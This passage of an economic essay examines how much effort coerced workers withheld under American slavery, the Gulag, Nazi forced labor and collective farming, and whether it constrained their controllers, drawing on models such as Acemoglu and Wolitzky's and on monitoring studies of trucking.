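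Punishment can itself make a worker unable to meet his norm. Suppose a prisoner can do 105 percent of the norm but holds back and does 95. The camp cuts his bread, and he loses 3 percent of his strength each week. After two weeks he can do only 99 percent of the norm (105 × 0.97²), so he will keep missing it even if he decides to obey. The threat of cutting rations is therefore useful only if the camp rarely carries it out.

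### What force adds to pay

The compliance condition takes the punishment as given. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, model an employer who chooses how much force to use and how much to pay. The worker then decides whether to accept his terms and how hard to work. Her effort, a, is the probability that the job succeeds. The employer sees only whether it succeeded, so he pays w for success and inflicts punishment p for failure. She accepts if

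a × w − (1 − a) × p − c(a) ≥ u − g

The left side is what she expects from staying, minus the cost of her effort, c(a). On the right, u is the value of her life elsewhere and g is the harm the employer can do to her if she refuses or tries to leave. Economists call this a participation constraint. Force loosens it, because a worker who would suffer for leaving will accept terms she would otherwise reject.

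In an invented example, a worker's effort costs her 10 and succeeds half the time, and her life elsewhere is worth 10. She will make the effort only if success leaves her at least 40 better off than failure. Without force, the employer has to pay her 40 for success and nothing for failure. Her expected pay of 20 just covers her effort and the life she gives up elsewhere. If he can threaten her with harm of 15 for leaving, he can pay 25 for success and punish failure with harm of 15. The difference is still 40, so she works as hard as before, but she ends up with −5 on average instead of 10.

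The threat saves the employer 15 each time she succeeds, or 7.5 on average. If she worked hard enough to succeed 80 percent of the time, the same threat would save him 12 on average. Force is therefore worth more to an employer who demands more effort. When force becomes cheaper, he uses more of it and gets more effort out of her.

This is Acemoglu and Wolitzky's main result, and they think it may explain the high productivity that Fogel and Engerman found on southern plantations. But the result does not mean that slavery is efficient. In the example, the threat leaves the worker 15 worse off and saves the employer at most 12, before paying for the guards. Because the worker is never certain to succeed, her loss from force in the model is always larger than the employer's gain.

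The result compares an employer who uses force with the same employer without it, not coerced workers with people who farm for themselves. Farmers who keep their whole crop also have a strong reason to work. In the model, coerced workers exert more effort than these farmers if force is cheap enough, but may exert less if it is expensive. The model is therefore consistent both with American slaves outproducing free farmers and with Russian serfs producing less than they later did as free peasants, so the table is only a weak test of it.

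A more specific prediction is that employers use less force on people with better alternatives, even though these people are the most likely to leave. Keeping them is expensive, so the employer settles for less effort, and force then saves him less. People with nowhere to go should therefore work harder. The estimates for prisoners of war in Germany are consistent with this. Soviet prisoners had far worse alternatives than French ones and may have held back only 5 percent of what they could do, against 11 percent for the French. However, the Soviet figure rises to 23 percent if hunger weakened them less than the lower estimate assumes.

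In the model, more productive employers also use more force, because success is worth more to them. The most productive owners outbid the others for slaves, so a slave market makes enslaved people worse off even if it doesn't increase their number. This fits the movement of American slaves to the newer cotton states, where plantations were more productive and, by many accounts, especially brutal.

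Historians have disagreed about whether a shortage of labor makes coercion more likely. The economist Evsey Domar argued in 1970 that it does, because free workers become expensive. Others pointed out that serfdom in western Europe declined after the Black Death had made labor scarce. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model allows for both outcomes, because scarce labor makes force more profitable by raising the price of what workers produce, but less profitable by improving workers' alternatives. They suggest that the second effect was stronger in western Europe, where serfs could escape to towns. Eastern Europe had fewer and weaker towns, and western buyers wanted its grain, so lords there tightened serfdom as the population fell. A labor shortage can also discourage coercion because a lord who pays for guards in advance may not find any workers to coerce.

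Chwe (1990), in *Why Were Workers Whipped?*, had already connected punishment with workers' poor alternatives. In Chwe's model, even a worker who tries hard sometimes fails, and an employer who sees only the result may punish her anyway. An adult who can leave will demand higher pay to accept this risk, so beating her is expensive. Chwe uses the model to explain why employers in the industrial revolution beat child workers but not adults. According to Acemoglu and Wolitzky, coercion usually makes work more efficient in Chwe's model. They reach the opposite conclusion because they let the employer make the worker's alternatives worse, while Chwe treats those alternatives as fixed.

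### Work that needs care

All of these models assume a single kind of effort. Fenoaltea (1984), in *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective*, distinguished effort-intensive work, which depends mainly on visible exertion, from care-intensive work, which depends on attention and judgment. He argued that close supervision and pain suit effort-intensive work, while ordinary rewards suit care-intensive work.

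One reason is that fear makes people more alert, which helps with digging or hauling but can ruin a delicate job. *Agency and Anxiety* (2010) describes a standard version of this idea, the inverted-U hypothesis. It predicts that some anxiety improves performance and too much worsens it, though the evidence is mixed.

Losses also differ because mistreated workers can take revenge by damaging tools, animals and plants. The more of these a worker handles, the more her goodwill is worth to the owner. Fenoaltea estimated that an American slave worked with about $200 of property that she could easily damage, a quarter of the price of an average slave. In Roman Italy, a slave could tend about five *iugera* of vines (roughly three acres). Planting each *iugerum* cost about as much as buying the slave, so he tended vines worth about five times his own price. Relative to the price of a slave, the Roman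 owner had very roughly 20 times as much to lose as the American owner.

Roman owners seem to have understood this. The agricultural writer Columella advised against chain gangs and wanted an overseer who could manage people without cruelty. He also recommended keeping slaves in the infirmary when they were only pretending to be ill. An owner who followed this advice knowingly gave up some labor, presumably because he expected to lose more by being harsh. Dari-Mattiacci's *Slavery and Freedom* describes a similar pattern across ancient Rome. Owners usually relied on physical punishment for simple manual tasks and on rewards, including freedom, for work that required thought and initiative.

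The silver mines at Potosí, in what is now Bolivia, also fit Fenoaltea's distinction. In the late colonial period, unfree workers carried and ground the ore there, while the skilled men who cut it from the seam were all free. But the distinction can be too easy to apply after the fact. Slave miners in the Chocó region of Colombia won their freedom unusually often, which seems to contradict the idea that mining suits force. Fenoaltea replies that these miners worked loose deposits near the surface, where recovering the gold took more care than effort. He may be right, but the theory would be more convincing with a measure of care that did not depend on how owners treated their workers.

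Acemoglu and Wolitzky give another reason why coercion is rarer in skilled work. In their model, a worker who becomes more useful to her current controller suffers more coercion, so she has a reason not to learn. A skill she could use elsewhere reduces coercion, because it improves her alternatives. Gulag prisoners who hid their qualifications until the camps offered shorter sentences behaved much as the model predicts. In such cases the lost output appears to come from a lack of skill, although the worker chose not to learn the skill or hid it.

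The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that strong incentives can do harm when an employer can measure only some of a worker's tasks. If an overseer weighs the cotton but doesn't check it for leaves and dirt, a picker who fears the whip will spend her time on weight and neglect cleanliness, especially if he pushes her harder for weight. Chinese villagers on piece rates likewise worked fast but carelessly.

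An employer can respond by weakening the incentive, for example by paying for time, or by dividing the work so that each person does only tasks the employer can check. According to an essay from the National Humanities Center, the gang system split cultivation into tasks simple enough for close supervision. Supervisors could easily see when a worker fell behind, and someone else was responsible for the parts of the job that needed more judgment.

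### Quotas and hidden capacity

Watching people work all day is expensive, so a controller may prefer to count their output at the end of the day. *An Economic Analysis of Slavery* (Barzel, 1977) uses this cost to explain output quotas. The owner sets an amount that a slave must deliver and lets her keep some or all of what she produces beyond it, which gives her a reason to work without an overseer watching. This also helps explain how some slaves saved enough to buy their freedom, and Fenoaltea cites Barzel's observation that those slaves had been expensive to supervise.

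Quotas are hard to set when the owner doesn't know how much each worker can produce. Suppose the most a slave on a farm can pick in a day ranges from 80 pounds of cotton for the weakest to 120 for the best. If the owner demands 100 pounds from everyone, the weaker pickers will fail however hard he beats them. If he demands 80, everyone can deliver, but the best picker can hold back a third of what she could pick.

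An overseer could set a separate quota for each person, but strong pickers would then have a reason to hide their strength, because he may raise the quota of anyone who picks more (the ratchet effect). Suppose he offers a prize for the highest weight, and the best picker could win it by picking 120 pounds. The prize is worth 10 to her, but he might then raise her quota from 80 pounds to 110. If avoiding the extra work is worth 1 a day to her, ten days of it cancel out the prize. The higher quota may last for the rest of her life, so she is better off picking slowly and letting someone else win.

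The ratchet effect should be strongest among people held for many years. A prisoner who expects to leave next week has less reason to hide how much he can do, since someone else will face the higher norm. Long-term ownership gives an owner a reason to keep slaves healthy, but it also encourages them to hide their capacity.

A controller could avoid this problem if workers believed his promise never to raise the norm. Such a promise is hard to believe when he has almost unlimited power over them and can break it once he knows how much they can do. Some medieval tenants had more assurance because custom fixed their tasks. In Russia, emancipation had its clearest effect on harvests where dues had probably been least settled before 1861.

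Controllers can also lose information when the people they pay to collect it don't report everything they see. If a foreman notices two slackers in five but reports only a quarter of them, a slacker's probability of punishment falls from 0.4 to 0.1. If the burden of full effort is 3 for each worker, the punishment now has to be worse than 30, instead of 7.5, to make them comply.

Foremen have several reasons to keep quiet about slacking. In the Gulag, a foreman's position depended on how well his crew appeared to be doing. Chinese team leaders were related to many of the people they supervised. A foreman may also take a bribe. If each of 20 workers saves effort worth 3 a day by slacking, together they could offer him favors worth up to 60 a day. The controller can outbid them with a larger reward for honest reports, but that adds to the cost of supervision. He can also send inspectors, but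 they may take bribes too.

Padded reports, which were routine in the Gulag, can also set off the ratchet effect. A controller who raises the norm in response punishes honest crews and teaches them to pad their own reports.

### Which estimates the theories explain

Cotton gangs fit the theories best. Their work was mostly effort-intensive, the overseer could compare people working side by side, and the workers had few chances to escape. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model and Fenoaltea's both predict high effort in these conditions. Neither shows how much of the plantations' advantage came from effort, because good land and valuable crops would have raised output anyway.

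The Chinese communes fit the theories of care and measurement, since a team leader could not easily check how well people had weeded. They are harder to reconcile with Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, which predicts that controllers will drive workers hard when the workers have poor alternatives. Commune members had poor alternatives because they could not leave their villages, yet they often worked slackly.

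The likely reason is that a team leader had little in common with the employer in the model. He kept only a small share of any extra grain and had to go on living among the people he punished. State officials had a stronger interest in the harvest, but they were too far away to watch the weeding. Workers with poor alternatives work hard only if someone who benefits from their effort can also enforce it.

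Fenoaltea would expect low output from forced labor in a skilled trade, and the Ruhr prisoners' output was low. The Potosí mine operators reserved the work at the seam for free men, but Germany's wartime shortage of miners gave the Ruhr mines less choice of workers. Still, the Ruhr figure is weak evidence for any theory of incentives, because inexperience and hunger alone could account for most of the shortfall.

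French prisoners on German farms fit Fenoaltea's theory less well. They worked for an enemy, in scattered places and with animals they could easily have neglected, but they produced 80 to 90 percent as much as German civilians. This is consistent with the theory if decent food and a place in the household served as rewards. A farmer with one or two prisoners could also see most of what they did without a foreman. Under the theory, the same prisoners should have produced little if guarded on a large estate, but there seem to be no separate figures for such estates.

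The slaves at the army forts are also a partial exception. Many did the same skilled jobs as free men, and the army apparently valued their work about as highly as the free men's. This could be because the slaves received small rewards, or because free men on monthly wages didn't work hard.

### Food and the controller's horizon

Hunger can explain much of the difference in output between French and Soviet prisoners in Germany. On average, a Soviet prisoner produced about 62 percent as much as a French one (52.5/85). If hunger reduced the Soviet prisoners to 65 percent of a healthy man's capacity, it accounts for about nine-tenths of the difference on a log scale. If it reduced them to 80 percent, it accounts for slightly less than half.

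Training matters more in explaining why prisoners in the Ruhr a generation earlier produced only about 61 percent as much, relative to German workers, as the Soviet prisoners did (32/52.5). If an untrained man digs 55 percent as much coal as an experienced miner, but does 85 percent as much as an experienced worker in an average factory job, this alone would reduce the Ruhr prisoners' relative productivity to 65 percent of the Soviet prisoners' (0.55/0.85). Under these guesses, differences in willingness to work would explain little of the gap.

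Hunger and lack of training were partly the controller's choice, and that choice depended on how long he expected to need the workers. Anderson and Tollison (1985), in *Life in the Gulag*, argue that slave owners kept their workers fit because a slave's market price fell if her health did. Suppose an owner can get an extra $15 of cotton this year by overworking a slave worth $750, but doing so lowers her value by 5 percent, or $37.50. He loses $22.50 overall. A camp commander in the same position gains the $15 and loses nothing, because he can't sell the prisoner and gets a replacement free.

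The Gulag rewarded commanders for meeting output targets. Better equipment or medical care took money they could spend elsewhere, including on themselves. Anderson and Tollison conclude that the camps could have high death rates without irrational malice from the people in charge. A commander would keep prisoners alive only as long as they were worth more to him than the trouble of replacing them, so he might still protect those he had trained.

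Some of the evidence for this argument is now in doubt. Anderson and Tollison cite an estimate that 40 million prisoners had died in Soviet camps before 1950, which is twice the highest estimate of how many people passed through the main camp system. They also rely on Fogel and Engerman's favorable account of slaves' food and health, which other historians have strongly disputed. But neither claim is needed for the basic comparison, which is that slave owners had to buy replacements and camp commanders did not.

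Anderson and Tollison also assume that the security police could fix a labor shortage by arresting more people. Ertz found strong archival evidence that the Gulag's leaders never tried to influence how many people the state arrested. The mass arrests of the late 1930s surprised them, and as the camps struggled to absorb the new prisoners, productivity fell sharply and the death rate more than doubled. Although commanders could expect more prisoners to arrive, they could not order them when they needed to meet a target. A careful commander therefore had some reason to protect the workers he had, though much less than an owner did.

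The cost of replacing a worker probably matters more than whether a state or a private owner controls them. I.G. Farben was a private company, but the SS replaced its sick prisoners at Auschwitz, and most of the prisoners the company used there died. Anderson and Tollison acknowledge that owners in parts of the Caribbean sometimes worked slaves to death, which they blame on badly functioning markets. A simpler explanation is that while the slave trade continued, a planter could often buy a new adult for less than it cost to keep an exhausted one alive or raise a child.

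A short horizon has a less predictable effect on output per worker than on death rates. Suppose a commander drives a prisoner to produce 110 percent of a free worker's output for six months, after which the exhausted man manages 50 percent for another six. His average for the year is 80 percent, but an inspector could have reported that he outworked free men or that he was lazy, depending on when the inspector visited.

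## Does withheld effort constrain the controller or mainly console the worker?

Withheld effort reduced what controllers took from coerced workers, but there is no clear case in which it alone made coercion unprofitable or ended a labor system. It probably helped end collective farming in Vietnam and China, along with food shortages and changes of leadership. Its value to the workers is easier to establish, because saving a little strength can keep a hungry person alive.

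A controller can lose a lot of output without having to do anything differently. Withheld effort materially constrains him only if it makes coercion unprofitable, denies him something he wants, such as a canal or a victory, or forces him to change how he treats the workers or runs the system. It can have one of these effects without the others. A state may lose money on every prisoner and still get its canal, and a profitable planter may still have to offer rewards because people work so badly without them.

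### When coercion stops paying

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a free worker produces goods worth 100 after the cost of materials and earns 70. A coerced worker costs the controller 25 in subsistence and 15 in guarding. If r is the coerced worker's relative productivity, the controller's surplus is:

100 × r − 25 − 15

Coercion breaks even when r is 0.40. The employer of a free worker keeps 30, so coerced labor is the better choice only when r is above 0.70. With free output y, free wage w, subsistence s and guarding g, the general conditions are:

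coercion pays if r > (s + g) / y

coercion beats free labor if r > 1 − (w − s − g) / y

| Relative productivity | Surplus from a coerced worker | Compared with a free worker |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 50 | 20 more |
| 0.75 | 35 | 5 more |
| 0.60 | 20 | 10 less |
| 0.40 | 0 | 30 less |
| 0.30 | −10 | 40 less |

A worker who could produce 90 but withholds a sixth of her effort produces 75. The controller's surplus falls from 50 to 35, a loss of 30 percent, and he would pay an overseer up to 15 to recover it. But he still keeps more than he would by hiring a free worker. He may also be content because he has never seen her produce 90 and doesn't know that she can.

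She would have to withhold more than 55 percent of her effort (1 − 40/90) to make coercion unprofitable. The estimates for the historical systems are all about a quarter or less. If a hungry, untrained prisoner can produce only 55, the controller would just break even when the prisoner withholds 27 percent, so slow work threatens the controller's surplus most where other causes have already reduced output.

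Reaching that point can endanger the prisoner, because a controller who gains nothing from him may stop feeding him rather than release him. Spoerer's rule of thumb for the German concentration camps is that prisoners were more likely to survive the more skill their job required. Employers had spent weeks training skilled prisoners and could not easily replace them. Prisoners therefore had reason to save their strength, but also to appear useful.

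The break-even point depends on costs that vary widely. Germany at first kept civilian workers from the Soviet Union in guarded camps behind barbed wire. According to Spoerer, the authorities realized after a few months that direct guarding was unnecessary, since the workers' homes were under German occupation or across the front. If guarding costs 5 instead of 15, coercion in the example is profitable above 0.30 and more profitable than free labor above 0.60.

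In the Gulag, costs moved in the other direction because the camps also had to feed and guard people who could not work. Gregory quotes an official complaint that the state budget did not cover this. If only two-thirds of prisoners work, each working prisoner has to cover the costs of one and a half people, and the break-even point rises from 0.40 to 0.60. Adding a wage of 10 raises it to 0.70, and coercion then beats free labor only if prisoners produce more than free workers do.

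That comparison assumes free workers are available at the ordinary wage, but in the Arctic they would have demanded far more. If a free worker there cost 140 and produced 100, a state determined to mine in the Arctic anyway would lose less money with prisoners as long as their relative productivity was above 0.30.

German firms often had no free workers to hire at any wage. Herbert's *Forced Laborers in the Third Reich* reports that Soviet miners in Germany at the end of 1942 produced 37 percent as much as German miners, excluding the one in six who were unfit for work. At the costs in the example, their output would have been worth less than their food and guards. Yet mining companies had pressed hardest for Soviet prisoners the year before. The companies fed them very little, and a mine without workers would have produced no coal.

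Spoerer (2002), in *Recent findings on forced labor under the Nazi regime*, writes that most German firms preferred foreign workers to cutting production, but that the profitability of forced labor remains an open question. After 1942, firms risked losing idle machines to competitors, so their willingness to take foreign workers doesn't prove that each worker earned them a profit.

The SS's attempt to make weapons inside its own camps came closest to failing the profit test. Herbert reports that the rifle workshop at Buchenwald needed about six times as many people as a private company for the same output. In September 1942, the SS gave up its plans for an arms business. Withheld effort may have contributed, but the SS also lacked machines and competent managers, and both private industry and the armaments ministry opposed the scheme. The prisoners gained nothing from the failure, because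 the SS hired them out to private firms instead.

### What full effort would have added in Germany

Johann Custodis estimates that foreign workers and prisoners produced about 7.5 percent of Germany's national product in 1944. The National WWII Museum's *Nazi Forced Labor Policy in Eastern Europe* puts their number at over 7.6 million that August, or a fifth of the labor force. Herbert's share is higher, at 26.5 percent of those employed, probably because his total leaves out people such as self-employed farmers and their families.

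The foreign workers' share of output was much smaller than their share of the workforce, and low productivity was only part of the reason. Custodis valued prisoners' work at German wages, adjusted for their lower productivity, and seems to have treated the other foreigners similarly. This leaves out the income from land and machines. If wages made up 60 percent of national product, a fifth of the workforce would have contributed 12 percent by working as productively as Germans. The estimate of 7.5 percent therefore implies that the foreigners were about 63 percent as productive as Germans.

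The table estimates how much more the foreign workers would have produced at full effort, assuming that they all withheld the same share of what they could do and that output rises in proportion to effort.

| Effort withheld | Foreign workers' output at full effort, share of 1944 national product | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.9% | 0.4 |
| 10% | 8.3% | 0.8 |
| 25% | 10.0% | 2.5 |

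Even the highest estimate of the gain equals less than 4 percent of German war spending, which was about 70 percent of national income. The true gain would probably have been smaller, since many factories were short of materials and some were in ruins.

The effect on weapons was larger, because foreigners made up about a third of munitions workers. If their relative productivity was 0.6, they supplied 23 percent of the effective labor there. Full effort would then have raised munitions output by about 2.6 percent if they were withholding a tenth of their effort, and by 7.7 percent if they were withholding a quarter. A few percent more tanks and shells would have killed more Allied soldiers, so the withheld effort mattered. But German arms output roughly tripled between early 1942 and the summer of 1944, while millions of reluctant foreigners joined the workforce, and the Allies together produced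 more than twice as much as the Axis powers. Withheld effort therefore fails the goal test here, unless keeping the German arsenal slightly smaller counts as denying Germany a goal.

Germany could not have continued the war if all its foreign workers had refused to work. Herbert argues that without them, farm and industrial output would have collapsed by 1942 at the latest, and he regards the forced labor program as a success from the rulers' point of view. Germany could bear a loss of 10 or even 25 percent of foreigners' output, and nobody could organize a complete refusal among people of some twenty nationalities in thousands of separate camps.

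The regime probably wasted more labor than the workers withheld. If all 7.6 million workers held back a tenth of what they could produce, Germany lost as much output as another 840,000 of them would have added. The 2 million Soviet prisoners whom the army let starve would have added more than twice that amount each year if they had lived and worked like the other foreigners. In the fall of 1943, the SS shot 17,000 Jewish workers from its own factories near Lublin, just as production there had increased. A controller who destroys this much labor for ideological reasons is unlikely to give up his goals because workers slow down.

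### Counting sabotage

The Reich Security Main Office directed the German security police. Soon after Germany's defeat, the former head of its section for foreigners estimated that foreigners had committed about 6,800 acts of sabotage in an average year, according to Spoerer. That is about one act a year for every 1,100 foreign workers at the 1944 peak. His office, which Spoerer calls "usually paranoid", had attributed almost all of them to personal motives.

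The estimate covers only the sabotage that police noticed, so it misses damage that competent saboteurs made look accidental. It also can't include most slow work. The Nazi Forced Labour Documentation Centre's *Punishment and violence* explains that the authorities treated slow work as equivalent to sabotage, but counting every instance would have produced a total far higher than 6,800.

For these 6,800 acts to reduce output as much as a 10 percent slowdown by all foreign workers, each would have had to destroy the annual output of about 124 workers. Wrecking a power station might destroy that much, but breaking a drill would not. The rocket works at Mittelbau-Dora may be an exception, since prisoners there organized sabotage and many V-2 rockets missed their targets. But the V-2 was a new and unreliable design, so nobody can say how many failures the prisoners caused.

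The police made far more arrests than one would expect from these sabotage figures. In the first nine months of 1943, the Gestapo arrested 260,000 forced laborers, according to the Nazi Forced Labour Documentation Centre's *Who wants to live, risks life*. At that rate, arrests over a full year would equal at least 4.6 percent of the foreign workforce. Many of these people had run away, stolen food or had a forbidden relationship with a German. Some had worked slowly, and the resources used to police them are also part of the regime's losses from withheld effort.

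Low output did lead to some better treatment. After the defeat at Stalingrad in early 1943, the German authorities trained more foreign workers and linked food to performance, and Herbert writes that this significantly improved their work. The 1944 concessions on pay and rations also had a political motive, because the regime hoped to turn Eastern Europeans against the advancing Red Army. These changes partly pass the policy test, but officials had mostly learned that starving people can't work, and they might have made the same changes even if no one had been withholding effort.

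### Why the Gulag closed

The Soviet leadership began to dismantle the Gulag within weeks of Stalin's death on 5 March 1953. According to Khlevnyuk, Beria proposed on 17 March to transfer the interior ministry's factories and building projects to civilian ministries, and the government agreed the next day. It soon canceled projects estimated to cost 49 billion rubles in total. An amnesty freed about 1 million of the 2.5 million prisoners, and on 28 March the justice ministry took over most of the camps. The dismantling was erratic and lasted until 1959.

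Money was a strong reason. The projects in the ministry's 1953 construction plans would cost an estimated 105 billion rubles in total, but the state had allotted only 13 billion for the year. At that rate, finishing them would have taken eight years. Guarding had also become more expensive. By Gregory's figures, the number of guards rose from 107,000 in 1941 to 257,000 in 1953, while the number of prisoners rose by only about a third. Khlevnyuk adds unrest and rebellions in the camps as a political cause.

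Withheld effort was probably at most a background cause of the camps' closing. Prisoners had been working badly for two decades, and officials had known it for years, yet the ministry's construction roughly doubled between 1949 and 1952. If low output had been enough to close the camps, the leadership would hardly have expanded them while Stalin was alive. Poor productivity more likely gave his successors a good argument for closing them, which they could not have done under him.

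Padded output figures also weakened any political effect of slow work by hiding evidence that forced labor was failing. Open strikes, such as those by prisoners at Norilsk and Vorkuta in the summer of 1953, were a clearer signal. They followed an amnesty that had excluded most political prisoners. The strikes came too late to explain Beria's decisions in March, but they probably hastened the releases that followed.

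Prisoners' low output had a clearer effect on camp policy. After the war, officials brought back sentence credits and introduced wages because threats were not getting enough work out of prisoners. Camp administrators short of guards also let many prisoners move around without an escort. Khlevnyuk compares the trend to turning slaves into serfs. The reforms left the camps in place, however, and may even have helped them last.

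### Who ended collective farming?

The political scientist Benedict Kerkvliet makes the best case for the power of everyday resistance in *The Power of Everyday Politics* (2005), a study of collective farming in northern Vietnam. Without organizing or ever openly confronting the state, villagers worked carelessly for the cooperative, saved their best manure for their own plots and quietly took over collective land. Local officials often went along and made secret contracts that let households farm separately. Kerkvliet argues that this behavior made the cooperatives unworkable and pushed the government to legalize household contracts in 1981 and to go much further in 1988.

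Kate Zhou argues in *How the Farmers Changed China* (1996) that farmers broke up the communes through a spontaneous movement without leaders or an ideology. In her account, they made private deals with local officials, sometimes with bribes, and the central government approved the breakup once it could no longer prevent it.

Other scholars give more credit to leaders. Jonathan Unger interviewed emigrants from 28 Chinese villages and found that officials above the village level had chosen the new system in nearly all of them. The campaign in Zhejiang to make reluctant villages switch also fits Zhou's account badly. Deng Xiaoping and provincial leaders such as Wan Li in Anhui had allowed the early experiments, which Mao would probably have stopped.

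Dali Yang, another political scientist, emphasizes the famine of 1959 to 1961. He found that when provinces adopted household farming two decades later, those where more people had starved tended to do so sooner. In his view, the famine had destroyed people's faith in the communes. On this account, farmers influenced the change because they had lived through the famine, not because they had withheld effort. But the hardest-hit provinces were also often poor, and poverty could have led them to switch early regardless of the famine.

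The earlier failures are the best evidence against crediting farmers alone. Many villages in Anhui divided their land among households in 1961, and Mao ended the practice the next year. In Vietnam's Vinh Phuc province, a local party leader allowed household contracts in 1966, and the national leadership stopped them in 1968. Villagers presumably disliked collective work as much then as they did ten years later. By about 1980, however, Mao was dead, and Vietnam had lost Chinese aid while fighting in Cambodia. Vietnam also had severe inflation and serious food shortages in the north before its 1988 reform.

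A government can tolerate slack work on collective farms for a very long time, as the Soviet Union did. It guaranteed farmers a regular wage from 1966 and imported large amounts of grain from the early 1970s, paid for partly with oil revenue, but it did not break up the farms. The poorer governments of Vietnam and China could not have afforded these measures so easily.

Farmers' resistance was therefore probably necessary for decollectivization but not sufficient. If people had worked as hard for the team as for themselves, leaders would have had little to gain from reform. But slack work changed policy only when the state badly needed more grain and its leaders were willing to abandon collective farming.

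Withheld effort was also only part of what farmers did, and perhaps not the part that most persuaded officials. Officials could blame a poor harvest on bad weather or lazy peasants, and respond with more discipline. A good harvest from secretly divided land was harder to dismiss, because it suggested that dividing the land could raise output at little expense. Much of the success that Kerkvliet and Zhou describe may be due to farmers working harder on such land.

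### Scott and his critics

James Scott's *Weapons of the Weak* (1985) made everyday resistance a major subject of research. Scott observed that open revolts are rare and usually end in defeat, so a historian who studies only revolts will conclude that peasants are mostly passive. Everyday resistance is far more common, needs little planning, and lets a person deny having meant anything by it. Scott argued that many such acts can together obstruct the state, much as tiny animals build a coral reef that can ground a ship.

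He argued that resistance does not have to be organized, unselfish or revolutionary. A peasant who hides grain to feed his children is acting in his own interest, but that interest conflicts with the landlord's. Requiring a higher motive would exclude most of what poor people do to defend themselves.

The village in Scott's book is a poor example of success. Farmers there had begun to hire combine harvesters, which took away much of poor villagers' paid work. Women who transplanted rice tried to delay work for farmers who used the machines, but they gave in when the farmers threatened to bring in other workers, and the combines stayed. As the break-even conditions suggest, withholding labor has little force when the employer has a cheap replacement.

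Scott's coral reef comparison is also misleading for withheld effort. If one worker in a million withholds 10 percent of her effort, the controller loses almost nothing, and if all million do, he loses 10 percent of his output. However many workers join in, the loss never exceeds the average share they each withhold. Withheld effort stops a controller only if his margin is smaller than that share. The comparison works better for desertion, because an army that has lost half its men may be unable to hold its line.

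The historian Eugene Genovese, in *Roll, Jordan, Roll* (1974), treated much of what American slaves did as both resistance and accommodation. Slaves and masters came to share an idea of a fair day's work, and slaves slowed down or complained when a master demanded more. This defended the customary limit but also implied that work within it was acceptable. In Genovese's view, this helped slaves survive and keep their self-respect without threatening slavery itself. His argument fits the profit test well, since a limit that both sides accept can leave the owner with a comfortable surplus.

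Scott would answer that people may act as if they accept a bargain because they have no safe way to reject it. He is right that obedience in front of the master proves little about what slaves believed. But the master's income depended on what they did, so he could profit from their work even if they privately hated him.

Lila Abu-Lughod, an anthropologist who lived with Bedouin families in Egypt, argued in a 1990 article that scholars romanticized resistance and were too quick to treat small acts of defiance as signs that power was failing. She proposed using these acts to find out how power worked. The women she knew resisted arranged marriages and mocked men in jokes and songs, but younger women who defied their elders by buying cosmetics and lingerie became more dependent on husbands with money. Similarly, a historian can infer from slow hoeing that someone was pressing people to hoe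 faster, but not that the pressure had failed.

Peter Kolchin, who compared American slavery with Russian serfdom, thought that historians had exaggerated slaves' independence in correcting the old picture of them as docile. American slaves usually lived near their owners on fairly small farms, and most of their resistance was individual. Russian serfs lived in large villages with their own communal institutions, often far from the lord, and could refuse work as a group or petition him. Differences like these affect how much effort a worker can withhold, so evidence from one system is a poor guide to another.

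### What the worker gained

Spoerer classifies forced laborers partly by whether they had what the economist Albert Hirschman called "exit," the ability to leave, and "voice," the ability to complain. Many people in German camps had neither, and working slowly was one of the few ways they could still affect what happened to them.

Withholding effort sometimes determined whether a worker survived. On Bliss and Stern's food figures, a man of 65 kilograms who gets 2,600 Calories a day and does moderate work loses about 80 grams a day, and a fifth of his weight in about 160 days. If he withholds a quarter of his effort, he loses 60 grams a day and reaches the same point after about 215 days. The eight extra weeks could save him if the war ends, the food improves or he gets an indoor job in that time.

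In this simple calculation, he does the same amount of work before he reaches that point, because 215 days at three-quarters effort equal about 160 days at full effort. But the controller gets the work later and has to feed and guard the man for eight more weeks. That loss is serious for a controller who needs a tunnel by the spring and has replacements waiting, but much smaller for one who can't replace the prisoner and will need him next year.

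Saving strength could also harm other prisoners. Where a crew had to meet a norm together, one man's slow work meant more work or less bread for the rest. But prisoners also helped each other. Some forced laborers in Germany formed secret groups that planned sabotage and uprisings, though most of these groups mainly helped members who were ill or wanted to escape, according to the Nazi Forced Labour Documentation Centre's *Flight and Resistance*.

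Dignity is harder to assess, because some people kept their self-respect by withholding their best work from the controller, while others did so by working well. Primo Levi, who survived Auschwitz-Monowitz, remembered an Italian bricklayer employed near the camp who hated the Germans and secretly brought Levi food. When the Germans ordered the bricklayer to build walls against bombs, he built them straight and solid out of professional pride.

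Withheld effort can constrain a controller and console a worker at the same time. Suppose that, with the costs used earlier, a worker could produce 80 but withholds 15 percent of her effort and produces 68. The controller's surplus falls from 40 to 28, and she keeps some strength for her own garden. Her slowness gives him a reason to replace coerced labor with free labor if he can hire free workers, who would leave him a surplus of 30, but otherwise he will keep her and accept the smaller surplus.

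## How much withheld effort does closer monitoring recover?

Closer monitoring has raised measured output among free workers by up to about 13 percent, but better scheduling and less theft may account for much of the gain. In one factory, however, output rose by roughly a tenth when managers could no longer see the workers. All of these studies cover workers who could leave, so they are only a rough guide to how much closer monitoring would raise output under coerced labor.

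The most that closer monitoring could add to output depends on how much effort the workers are withholding. If they withhold a tenth of what they can do, full effort would raise output by 11 percent (1/0.9), and if they withhold a quarter, by 33 percent (1/0.75). A quarter is about the highest estimate for any of the historical systems. Real monitoring would recover less, because it never catches everything.

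### Trucks

American trucking firms began installing on-board computers in the late 1980s. The simpler ones, called trip recorders, stored a truck's speed and stops. When the truck returned, the dispatcher, who assigns trucks to loads, could see whether the driver had sped or taken unauthorized breaks. More advanced computers also showed the dispatcher where the truck was and let him send the driver new instructions during the trip.

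Hubbard (2003), in *Information, Decisions, and Productivity*, used US Census Bureau data to compare individual trucks with and without on-board computers. In 1997, trucks with the advanced computers covered 13 percent more loaded miles in the periods when they were in use. Hubbard attributed this mainly to dispatchers finding new loads sooner, and found little evidence that drivers had worked harder. About three-quarters of the benefit came from long-haul trucks with ordinary trailers. These trucks had the most to gain from a well-chosen return load.

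Firms chose which trucks to equip and probably started with those that would benefit most, so other trucks might have gained less. Many long-distance drivers were also paid by the mile. They already lost money when they stopped, so monitoring their idle time would recover little effort.

In the four-factor formula, the 13 percent gain counts as organization rather than effort. Someone who controls coerced workers could get the same kind of gain even if the workers withheld as much effort as before.

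### Restaurants and call centers

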